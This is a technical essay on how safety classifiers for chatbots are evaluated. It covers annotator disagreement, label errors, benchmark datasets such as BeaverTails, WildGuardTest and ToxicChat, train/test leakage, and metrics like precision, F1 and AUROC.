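The first step is to build a vocabulary of concepts. GPT-4o listed the safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public set of prompts and replies with safety labels. The researchers removed near-duplicates, grouped similar items and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that software can compare meanings, then identified the concepts in each text, about ten on average. These concepts record only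 what a text mentions, and the next step determines whether the mention is harmful.

Oesterling and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each annotator's labels. Each model treats a text as safe unless the concepts provide evidence of harm. They reason that people call a text unsafe because it contains something offensive, not because it lacks a harmless topic such as restaurant recommendations. They tried two versions of this idea.

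One is non-negative logistic regression. Let cⱼ be 1 if concept j is present and 0 if not. The model estimates

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wⱼcⱼ)), with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

The constant b is negative, so a text with no relevant concepts counts as safe. Each weight wⱼ can only move the estimate towards unsafe. In the model fitted to GPT-4o's labels, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.33, so its presence multiplies the odds of an unsafe label by e^1.33, or about 3.8.

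The other version is a list of rules, and a text is unsafe if it satisfies any of them. Each rule requires either one concept or several together. For GPT-4o, "weaponry" is a rule by itself, while "substances" has to occur with another concept, such as "drug consumption methods".

Both versions are easy to read, but neither allows a concept to make a text safer, so neither can directly represent an exception such as "weapons are unsafe unless the text is a museum catalogue". The model can only list the combinations in which weapons are unsafe. An annotator who applies a policy's exceptions carefully may therefore look inconsistent.

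### How well the inferred rules fit

The first tests used five language models as annotators, two from OpenAI and three from Qwen. On BeaverTails replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances, pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the texts. The models were told only to answer "safe" or "unsafe", with no policy to follow, so these rates measure how much their default criteria differ. A shared policy would probably reduce the disagreement, but He and colleagues' experiment with the rules in Claude's constitution suggests that a lot could remain.

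The table shows how well the or-lists predicted labels on held-out texts. Recall is the share of the texts the annotator labeled unsafe that the or-lists also labeled unsafe.

| Annotator | BeaverTails accuracy | BeaverTails recall | WildGuardMix accuracy | WildGuardMix recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2 7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
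| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Original dataset labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

Logistic regression reached similar accuracy, from 73% to 90% on BeaverTails. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but this holds for at most three of the five model annotators on BeaverTails and none on WildGuardMix. The recall figures are more worrying, because a model that labels texts "safe" by default can score well on accuracy while missing many unsafe ones. On WildGuardMix, the rules missed between 38% and 52% of the unsafe labels. Oesterling and colleagues see little loss in moving their concepts from one dataset to the other, but recall on the original labels fell from 88% to 62%. The rules describe a good part of each annotator's behaviour but leave much of it unexplained.

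The researchers ran two further tests of whether the rules captured the right things. In the first, they instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one role, "Alice", and drugs as safe in another, "Bob". They then fitted a model to each set of labels and compared the two. As expected, the concepts unique to Alice's model were all about drugs, and those unique to Bob's were all about weapons. This shows that the method can detect a large, clean difference, but real annotators rarely differ so neatly.

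The second test was counterfactual. The researchers took a text that an annotator had labelled unsafe and identified the concepts responsible for the fitted model's classification. GPT-4o then removed those concepts with as few edits as possible. If the concepts had influenced the annotator, its label should change to safe. The edits changed a large proportion of the labels, and the fitted models matched the annotators on most of the edited texts.

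However, the edits were not always good tests. Sometimes GPT-4o left the content unchanged and added a note that it was fictional. Some successful edits were also uninformative. One changed instructions for shipping a bomb to a friend into instructions for shipping a gift. Almost any annotator would accept the new version, so their acceptance doesn't show which concepts had mattered in the original.

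### What the method found among human raters

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES-350, the set of 350 conversations with 123 raters each. They added concepts for what the user and the chatbot were doing, such as "model: changing the subject", because raters had to judge only the chatbot's reply. They fitted one model to each rater's labels and another to the expert labels, then looked for rules that appeared in a rater's model but not in the experts' model.

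Some raters misread the task and labelled a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some thought its follow-up questions encouraged the user to continue with a harmful topic. The experts labelled the example conversations safe in all three cases. The last two objections were based on reasonable readings of the policy, which did not specify how a chatbot should deflect. A developer could address them with a sentence or two in the guidelines.

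The sample that Oesterling and colleagues studied may contain more careless work than their paper suggests. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low quality, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. But Oesterling and colleagues report 43,050 annotations, which matches 350 conversations times all 123 raters. Some individual rules could therefore describe raters who weren't reading the conversations.

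To look for differences in values, the researchers fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot answered kindly and eventually asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled that unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

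To check whether such rules explained real differences, the researchers took the conversations that group A labelled unsafe and group B labelled safe, and calculated the share that satisfied a rule unique to A and no rule common to both. The results generally supported the rules. But a model fitted to A's labels will tend to contain rules for whatever A alone flagged, so a positive result is partly due to the method itself. With 350 conversations and many pairs of groups, some of the rules are also likely to be due to chance.

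Oesterling and colleagues do not claim a causal link between identity and safety values, and they warn against using their results to predict what any individual will think. Other work on the same data supports this caution. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which examined whether disagreement divides annotators into opposing camps, found that most DICES conversations do not polarise their raters.

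They also compared each group's model with one fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A classifier trained on the majority labels would never learn these objections. The group rules explained less of the disagreement for Gen Z, women, white raters and people with a degree, who were the largest groups in their categories and so had more influence on the majority.

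The researchers suggest adding the rules unique to underrepresented groups to the majority's model, so that it flags anything that any group considers harmful. This would protect people whose concerns the majority overlooks, but the resulting criterion would be stricter than any single group's. A minority can also believe that the majority is too strict, for instance about frank discussion of sex or drugs. Majority voting discards that view too, and a method whose rules can only count against a text cannot directly recover it.

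### Relabelling WildGuardMix

Different annotators can also label the same dataset quite differently. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. The students saw only the prompt, not its original label. They wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers later reduced these ratings to two labels.

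The students' labels matched the original ones for 72.5% of prompts. Another 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. These are percentages of all relabelled prompts, so the share of originally safe prompts that changed is higher than 15.2%.

The 27.5% figure comes from a sample of borderline prompts, so it is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole. The researchers deliberately chose prompts to which three small classifiers gave an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were adversarial prompts, which disguise a request with a story or a role.

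The students weren't very consistent with each other either. On prompts that more than one of them labelled, kappa was 0.55, which corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 78% if they used the two labels about equally often. In that case, they agreed with the original labels only slightly less often than with each other, and much of the 27.5% disagreement may reflect the difficulty of the prompts.

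Ferrao and colleagues have some evidence that the new labels are better. They trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels, and its average F1 on held-out data rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the students' labels. That gain is small, about equal to the margin of error the paper gives for another of its models. Adding the students' descriptions of the user's intent raised the average F1 to 0.822, so the descriptions seem to help at least as much as the new labels.

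Relabelling projects differ in the direction of their changes. Gemini moved nearly 29 texts to safe for each one it moved to unsafe, whereas the students moved slightly more prompts to harmful than away from it. In DICES, the experts were much stricter than the crowd. These differences suggest that each new annotator applies a new criterion as well as correcting mistakes. If the projects were only correcting a shared excess of false alarms or of missed harms in old datasets, one would expect their changes to go in the same direction.

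### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random. A perfect classifier will then score 90%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. More generally, if a classifier's true accuracy is a and the label error rate is e, the classifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e = 0.1, a true accuracy of 95% is measured as 86%, and one of 90% is measured as 82%, so the gap between the two classifiers shrinks from five points to four. In general, label noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, which makes good classifiers harder to tell apart.

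Label errors can lower measured recall much more when unsafe texts are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are truly unsafe, and 10% of the labels in each class are wrong. Then 90 unsafe texts and 90 safe texts are labeled unsafe. A perfect classifier flags the 100 truly unsafe texts and matches 90 of the 180 unsafe labels, so its measured precision is 90% but its measured recall is only 50%. If half of the texts were unsafe, both would be 90%.

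Labelling errors are seldom random, and systematic errors can raise a classifier's score. If a keyword rule produced the labels in both the training and test data, a classifier can learn the rule and reproduce its errors. With 10% of the labels wrong, such a classifier could score 100% while classifying only 90% of the texts correctly. A classifier that made no mistakes would score 90%, so a higher score may mean that the classifier has learned the labelling errors.

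### When a developer corrects the test

After reviewing HaloGuard's apparent failures against their constitution, its developers rescored both models on the labels they had changed. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents the new scores as "de-noised":

| Model and labels | F1 | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, original | 90.9 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.8B, corrected | 95.3 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
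| 4B, original | 92.1 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 4B, corrected | 95.9 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

Another table in the same report gives original error rates of 4.7% and 7.7% for the 4B model, so the model's improvement is uncertain even apart from questions about the method.

The developers judged the label wrong in 77% of the cases where HaloGuard had apparently missed something harmful, but in only 3% of its apparent false alarms. By those rates, about 98% of the changed labels went from harmful to safe. The prompts they relabelled safe included "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". They argue that annotators tend to label borderline texts harmful out of caution.

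That explanation is plausible, and few people would want a chatbot to refuse the joke, but the same pattern would appear if HaloGuard's constitution were more permissive than the policies behind the tests. Ferrao and colleagues' students rated a request for an insult about someone's hairy back as completely harmful. Under their criterion, some of HaloGuard's corrections would look like mistakes.

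The main objection is that the developer is changing the test to fit its own policy. The classifier's training data came from the constitution, so a review against that constitution will tend to favor the classifier. The corrected scores give some idea of how well HaloGuard follows its constitution, but they don't allow a fair comparison with other guard models. A rival that also classified the joke as harmless would score higher with the corrected label, but the developer published no corrected scores for rivals.

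*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a text breaks a written policy. In their audit, its developers highlight replies that earlier annotators labelled safe but that they consider unsafe, including one that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. HaloGuard's developers, by contrast, decided that the tests contained too many harmful labels. Each team judged the disputed labels by the policy its own system applies, and concluded that the system was better than its score.

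*Just Ask Jev* (2026), which describes a detector of alignment failures in AI systems, handled disputed labels more cautiously. It reviewed 311 items individually and attributed 79 to errors by its own model. Another 89 had labels with a definite defect, 46 involved a questionable interpretation in the label or scoring, 75 lay at the boundary of what the benchmark was meant to measure, and 22 were left unclassified. The main results use the official labels, and the paper gives corrected figures separately so that readers who disagree with the corrections can ignore them.

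## Choosing the test data

Nearly all published scores for safety classifiers come from eleven public datasets. The datasets differ in the kind of text they contain, who labelled it and how much of it is unsafe, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

OpenAI released the oldest of them with a paper on its moderation system, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled messages that real users sent to Vicuna, a chatbot with a free online demo. Two of the largest sets come from Peking University. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged prompts together with their replies, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) added three levels of severity. The sizes below are for whole datasets, although papers usually test on only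 part of each.

| Dataset | Size | Unit labelled | Source of texts | Source of labels | Unsafe | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (2022) | 1,680 | Single text | Web pages and model-written text | OpenAI's annotators | 31% | Telling harmful content from harmless mentions |
| ToxicChat (2023) | 10,166 | Prompt | Real users | Four researchers, after an automatic filter | 7% | Realistic chat, false alarms |
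| BeaverTails (2023) | 99,734 | Prompt and reply together | Provocative human prompts, model replies | Crowdworkers | 55% | Harmful replies |
| SafeRLHF (2024) | 265,000 | Prompt and reply together | Mostly model-written prompts, model replies | People and AI jointly | About half | Degrees of severity |
| Aegis (2024) | About 26,000 | Prompts and exchanges | Human prompts, model replies | Trained annotators | – | A strict criterion |
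| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | 34,248 | Prompt and reply | Mostly human prompts, model replies | People for prompts, several models for replies | – | Many harm categories |
| WildGuardTest (2024) | 1,725 | Prompt, reply and refusal separately | Mostly model-written | Human annotators | 44% of prompts | Disguised requests |
| HarmBench (2024) | 400 | Prompt | Researchers | Unsafe by design | 100% | Missed harmful requests |
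| SimpleSafetyTests (2023) | 100 | Prompt | Researchers | Unsafe by design | 100% | A quick check for gross failures |
| XSTest (2023) | 450 | Prompt | Researchers | Set by design | 44% | Harmless requests that look harmful |
| Think (2025) | – | Reasoning trace and reply | Reasoning models answering BeaverTails prompts | The Qwen team's annotators | – | Reasoning traces |

HarmBench and XSTest also have versions with labelled replies. The share for SafeRLHF is inferred from the accuracy and error rates that Ji and colleagues report for existing classifiers.

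Some dataset sizes are easy to misread. The 330,000 examples often attributed to BeaverTails are annotations. Crowdworkers judged each exchange about three times, and the exchanges use only 16,851 prompts. ToxicChat includes thousands of messages that its annotators never read, because Lin and colleagues treated a message as non-toxic if Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave it a very low score. In a trial, this filter missed one of 48 toxic messages. Lin and colleagues score classifiers only on the messages that people labelled.

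### Sets with no safe texts

HarmBench's prompts and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful requests, so a program that flagged everything would get full marks. There are no safe texts to flag by mistake, which means that precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall, R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

This makes poor results look better than they are. The largest version of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, has an F1 of 57.3 on HarmBench's prompts, which means it caught about 40% of them. Differences near the top of the scale are tiny, since an F1 of 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests means one missed prompt out of 100, and 99.0 means two.

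An experiment in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) shows how test sets without safe texts can favor a classifier that flags too much. GLiGuard is a small encoder that predicts whether a prompt is safe, which harm categories it falls into, and which jailbreak strategy it uses. The experiment compared the safety prediction alone with a stricter rule that also flagged any prompt for which the model predicted a harm category or a jailbreak strategy. The stricter rule raised F1 from 93.4 to 98.7 on SimpleSafetyTests and from 95.8 to 99.3 on HarmBench. On the OpenAI set, which contains safe texts, F1 fell from 73.0 to 66.9. A developer who tested only on the first two sets would have adopted the rule and discovered the false alarms only after release.

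Both sets are also close to saturation, the point at which good classifiers score so near the maximum that the set can no longer rank them. The table compares the best F1 on prompts in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) with two results from 2026.

| Prompt set | Best in October 2025 | GLiGuard (May 2026) | HaloGuard 4B (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
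| HarmBench | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 87.5 | 96.2 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | – | 88.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.8 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.1 | 69.0 | 87.4 |
| ToxicChat | 82.8 | – | 84.5 |

WildGuardTest may be the next set to saturate, though only HaloGuard scores near the top so far. The other sets seem to leave more room for improvement, but wrong labels put the realistic maximum score somewhere below 100. None of the reply sets is saturated. The best F1 on HarmBench's replies in these reports is 91.0, and Qwen3Guard's best on Think is 84.0.

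The ToxicChat row also shows how the choice of baseline affects a comparison. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the 4B model leads the strongest rival on that set by 8.9 points, but it lists Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, which is poorly suited to ToxicChat. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard scores 82.8, which reduces the lead to 1.7 points.

### One classifier, several criteria

Low recall can mean that a classifier is poor, or that the annotators were stricter than the policy the classifier learned. Jiao and colleagues found large gaps in recall when they tested existing guard models. The smallest Qwen3Guard had 95% recall on SafeRLHF but 63% on Aegis. Llama Guard 3 1B had 90% precision on BeaverTails but 54% recall, so the annotators labeled about two-thirds more exchanges unsafe than it did. BeaverTails' 14 harm categories include "controversial topics, politics" and "non-violent unethical behavior",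 which a guard model built on a narrower policy is unlikely to flag.

The 63% recall also depends on whether the model runs in strict or loose mode. The Qwen team reports an F1 of 90.8 for the same model on Aegis in strict mode and 76.9 in loose mode. A recall of 63% limits F1 to about 77 even with perfect precision, so Jiao and colleagues probably measured the loose mode. An operator who read only the 63% figure might reject a classifier that needed to be switched to strict mode.

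Labeling standards differ more between prompt datasets than between reply datasets. Switching the largest Qwen3Guard between strict and loose mode changes its F1 a lot on prompts, but by less than two points on six of the seven English reply sets. The Qwen team suggests that developers have different ideas about what a prompt filter is for. Some would let a borderline prompt through and trust the model to answer it safely, while others would block it before it reaches the model. This seems plausible, because a question about lock-picking could lead to several kinds of answer, but annotators can judge an existing answer by what it contains.

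The effect can be most extreme on a company's own test set. The Qwen team built one on politically sensitive topics, with 1,412 prompts in Chinese. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 on it, the best rival 48.3, and WildGuard 17.8. The rivals' developers had mostly not set out to detect what the Qwen team calls politically sensitive. The low scores don't necessarily reflect worse performance in Chinese, since WildGuard scores 82.0 on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest.

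The meaning of "unsafe" can differ between test sets. ToxicChat's annotators were looking for toxicity, which includes insults. HaloGuard's developers wanted to detect requests for harmful help, and they report that an obscene insult aimed at the chatbot correctly gets a score near zero. They left out RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, for this reason. Moderation tools built for posts and comments can miss harmful requests, because a polite request for help with a fraud contains nothing they were built to detect. Ji and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service had 96% precision but 5% recall on SafeRLHF, and Lin and colleagues found that it had 84% precision and 12% recall on ToxicChat.

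Two papers can also report very different scores on what appears to be the same dataset. The Qwen team gives Qwen3Guard 4B an F1 of 69.8 on SafeRLHF in strict mode, while Jiao and colleagues give it 89.2. Jiao and colleagues average the F1 for unsafe texts with the F1 for safe ones, but this cannot explain the gap, because even a perfect score on the safe texts would bring the average only to 84.9, and loose mode would make it lower. The two teams must have used different texts, labels or ways of reading the model's output. Zaratiana and colleagues report 84.5 for GLiGuard on SafeRLHF, 14 points above the best older model, which scores 70.5. Their scores for the older models match the Qwen team's, so some or all of GLiGuard's lead could come from similar differences in testing. Comparisons are safest when a single team runs every classifier on the same files.

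### Training on the benchmark

Many of these datasets have both a training and a test split. The two usually share annotators, a policy and a source of texts, so a classifier trained on the training split has an advantage on the test split over classifiers trained on other data.

Lin and colleagues measured how much a classifier can gain when its training data comes from the same source as the test data. They trained the same small encoder on ToxicChat's training half and on each of six other datasets, mostly about toxic language. On ToxicChat's test half, the version trained on ToxicChat reached an F1 of 72.1. The best of the others reached 51.6, and training on all six combined gave 42.7. The ToxicChat version had learned both how people write to a chatbot and how four particular researchers define toxicity, and we can't tell from its score how much each helped.

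GuardZoo comes closer to separating the effect of new texts from that of a new criterion, because Mo and colleagues relabelled all nine of its sources under one taxonomy. They trained guard models on seven sources and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and the OpenAI set. F1 for Qwen3Guard 8B fell from 91.3 on the familiar sources to 36.9 on the new ones, and F1 for Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 90.5 to 66.1. Some of the drop is probably due to unsafe texts being rarer in the new sources, which lowers F1 even if the error rates stay the same. Accuracy for Qwen3Guard 8B fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5%. But the mix changed in the same way for Llama Guard, and its F1 fell far less, so much of Qwen3Guard's drop must come from how it handles unfamiliar text.

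Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN, the probe-based classifier, on the training splits of the seven benchmarks in their main comparison, but ran the rival guard models as released. SIREN's precision and recall stayed close together on every set, and Jiao and colleagues suggest that language models already contain a consistent, general concept of harm. A simpler explanation is that SIREN learned how strict each set is, because it was trained on labelled examples from all seven and the sets are easy to tell apart. A web page from the OpenAI set, for example, looks nothing like a prompt from Aegis. The test on Think is better evidence for a general concept, because SIREN had no training examples from Think and still beat the guard models. However, Think is not fully independent of the training data, since its prompts come from BeaverTails' test set and SIREN was trained on the rest of BeaverTails.

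Using a benchmark indirectly in training also makes it a less independent test. HaloGuard's developers wrote their own training texts but modelled the style on existing ones, including about 49,500 records from WildGuard, 30,000 from Aegis 2.0 and 5,000 from ToxicChat. They took only the training splits of benchmarks and kept records that came from benchmarks out of their own test split. This is much more careful than most, but the model was still trained on texts similar in style to those three test sets. The same pool contains about 21,000 records derived from XSTest, which has only 450 prompts, so XSTest would be a poor independent test of HaloGuard.

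### Splitting by concept

A developer who builds a new dataset has to divide it into training and test data. Assigning each text at random fails when the dataset contains several versions of the same thing.

In the smaller release of BeaverTails, three-quarters of the prompts have exactly three replies. If a developer puts a random 10% of the exchanges in the test set, a test exchange with one of these prompts will have a prompt that is new to the classifier only if the other two exchanges with that prompt are also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the training set contains the same prompt with a different reply and a label. If the prompt is bad enough that every reply tends to be unsafe, the classifier can get the answer right by memorizing the prompt.

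A dataset may contain a prompt along with a paraphrase, a role-play version, a Base64 version (text encoded as letters and digits) and a Thai translation. Removing duplicates doesn't catch these variants, because they are different strings, so some can end up in the training data and others in the test data. *SalamahBench* has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in six varieties of Arabic, and anyone who trained on part of it and tested on the rest would have to keep all six versions of a prompt in the same part.

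HaloGuard splits its data by concept instead. It groups each base prompt with everything derived from it, including its harmless twin, all its disguised and encoded versions, and all their translations. A hash function turns the group's identifier into a number that is effectively random but always the same for that identifier, and the number determines whether the whole group goes into training, evaluation or test. A Polish translation added later automatically joins the rest of its group.

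Both members of a counterfactual pair also need to stay in the same split, even though their labels differ. If the arsonist's request about accelerants is in the training set and the fire investigator's is in the test set, *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that the score would measure recognition of a shared topic and vocabulary rather than the ability to judge intent. The leak could lower the score, because a classifier that had memorised the topic as unsafe would get the investigator's request wrong. It could also raise the score, since a classifier that had learned how paired requests differ in style might get the answer right without understanding either request.

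Splitting by concept still leaves related material on both sides. One arson prompt can be in training while another, with a different base text, is in the test set, and the same generator wrote both under the same constitution. The test result measures how well the classifier applies a familiar policy to new examples in a familiar style. A developer has to hold out a whole subcategory to test how the classifier handles a new subject, and a whole source, as Mo and colleagues did, to test how it handles a new kind of user.

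### A selection for a homework assistant

Suppose a school wants to filter requests to a homework assistant for pupils aged 11 to 16. Its policy allows questions about war, drugs and reproduction when they plausibly relate to schoolwork. It blocks sexual content and bullying, and it flags any sign of self-harm so that staff can follow up.

Five of the public sets would be useful:

- XSTest, because a filter that stops pupils from asking how to kill weeds or bacteria will not last long in a school.
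- OpenAI Moderation, because its policy explicitly permits sex education, neutral descriptions of violence and hate speech quoted for comment. These turn up constantly in history, biology and English. The texts are mostly passages rather than questions, so they test what happens when a pupil pastes in a source.
- WildGuardTest's prompts, because some pupils will try to get round the filter.
- Aegis, because its annotators counted many borderline prompts as unsafe, and a school may want to do the same.
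- SimpleSafetyTests, as a pass-or-fail check. With only 100 prompts, staff can read every miss.

The school can leave out HarmBench, which would add little to SimpleSafetyTests for this purpose. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF label a prompt together with its reply, so they can't fairly score a filter that sees only the prompt. Think is relevant only if the filter also reads the assistant's reasoning. Aegis 2.0 is optional. ToxicChat is harder to decide on. Its messages come from real users and are mostly safe, but those users were trying out a new chatbot in spring 2023, and the labels concern toxicity. The safe messages could serve as a rough check for false alarms.

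The school should borrow the texts but not rely on the labels. Two members of staff could relabel a few hundred items from each set under the school's own policy and discuss the ones they disagree on. Their disagreements would also show them where the policy is unclear. If the filter's developer trained it on WildGuard or Aegis, the school should give the filter's results on that set less weight.

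None of the eleven sets consists of pupils' requests, so the school must collect those itself. Markov and colleagues had a similar problem at OpenAI, where models trained on public data did badly on the company's own traffic. For self-harm, a model trained on public and synthetic texts had an area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that covers all thresholds, of 0.086 on real traffic. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of that traffic to the training data raised the score to 0.621. These results concern training data, but they also suggest that a good score on public data may be a poor guide to how well a model works for a particular group of users.

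A random sample of requests, with names removed, is right for measuring false alarms, but it will contain very few of the cases that matter most. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts. At that rate, 10,000 requests would include about four cases, and finding 100 would mean reading about 250,000 requests. The rate among pupils may well be different, but it is probably still too low for random sampling to be a practical way to find these cases.

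OpenAI used a model to pick out texts that it scored as likely to be unsafe or gave an uncertain score, and sent those to annotators along with a random sample. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke a rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For a test set, the school should keep the two samples separate, or weight each text by how likely it was to be picked, because otherwise unsafe requests will look far more common than they are. It should also avoid relying only on the filter under test to find unsafe requests, because any that the filter confidently scores as safe would never reach the annotators, and the school would not learn about those misses.

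Teachers can fill the remaining gaps by writing counterfactual pairs for their own subjects, such as a question about how explosives were used in the First World War and one about how to make them. Invented texts tend to be longer and tidier than what a 12-year-old types, so the school should report the results on them separately.

If the school also uses some of these requests to train or adjust the filter, it has to split them by concept. Thirty pupils with the same worksheet will send thirty versions of the same question, and a random split would put most of them in training and a few in the test. The school should group requests by assignment, or by pupil when one pupil keeps rewording a blocked request, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test.

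## Scoring a classifier

Once the test texts have reference labels, a researcher runs the classifier on them and counts four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe text that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe text that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe text that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe text that it lets through. These four counts make up the confusion matrix.

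Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. On 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts, its confusion matrix would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts | 950 (TP) | 50 (FN) |
| Safe texts | 10 (FP) | 990 (TN) |

The common measures combine these counts in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of unsafe texts does the classifier flag? | 95% |
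| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of safe texts does it flag? | 1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of its flags are correct? | 99% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Are precision and recall both high? | 0.97 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | What share of all texts does it get right? | 97% |

Some papers report the complement of one of these measures. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers reasoning traces, reports the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate.

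F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. The formula doesn't include true negatives.

### The same classifier in live traffic

Suppose the same classifier screens a million chatbot prompts, of which 0.1% are unsafe. It flags 950 of the 1,000 unsafe prompts, as before. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 safe ones, which is 9,990 prompts. Precision is 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%, and F1 is 0.16. Accuracy is 99.0%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 99.9%.

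The classifier has not got any worse. Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class of text, so they don't change when the mix of classes does. Precision compares counts from both classes. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and π the base rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

F1 = 2rπ / (rπ + π + f(1 − π))

The second formula is a rearrangement of one in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021). With r = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the two formulas give:

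| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 7% | 87.7% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.16 |

A classifier's F1 can therefore differ between two datasets even when its error rates are the same on both. The difference is larger for a weaker classifier. With 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate, F1 would be 0.91 if 44% of prompts were harmful, as in WildGuardTest, and 0.58 if 7% were, as in ToxicChat. Differences in criteria explain some of the low scores on ToxicChat, but its small share of harmful prompts would lower scores even without those differences.

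When unsafe texts are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Increasing the example classifier's recall to 100% would raise precision in the stream from 8.7% to only 9.1%, while cutting its false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 48.7%.

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski et al., 2026) compared small Polish classifiers on prompts from real users. The paper's own model had a false positive rate of 0.63% and a precision of 77.65%, compared with 4.70% and 31.55% for HerBERT-PL-Guard, another model of the same size. These figures imply that the two models caught almost the same number of unsafe prompts, so nearly all of the gap in precision came from the difference in false alarms.

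An earlier version of Bielik Guard flagged crime too readily. Correcting this raised precision on the real prompts from 67% to 78%, but lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.71 on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 toxic prompts. That set has almost no safe texts, so flagging fewer of them could barely raise the score, and a team that relied on this benchmark would have kept the worse version.

Precision depends on the kind of safe text as well as the amount. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. If 2% of runs were attacks, one detector's precision would be 11.7% when all the other runs were ordinary, but 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks. Similarly, XSTest's safe prompts are meant to look harmful, so a false positive rate measured on them is a poor estimate of the rate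 on ordinary traffic.

### Measures that cover every threshold

All of these figures describe a classifier at one threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more texts, so recall and the false positive rate rise together, and a graph of one against the other is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half:

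AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

where s₁ is the score of the unsafe text and s₀ that of the safe one. It answers the question of how well the classifier ranks texts. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the base rate.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall at the k-th threshold, counting down from the highest, then

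AUPRC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

AUPRC is the average precision of the flags as the classifier finds more of the unsafe texts. Random guessing scores about the same as the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than guessing on a balanced set but impressive in the million-prompt stream.

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. One of the detectors of hijacked agents has an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs were attacks, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. AUROC includes ranking performance at false positive rates of 30% or 60%, which are too high for a filter in practice.

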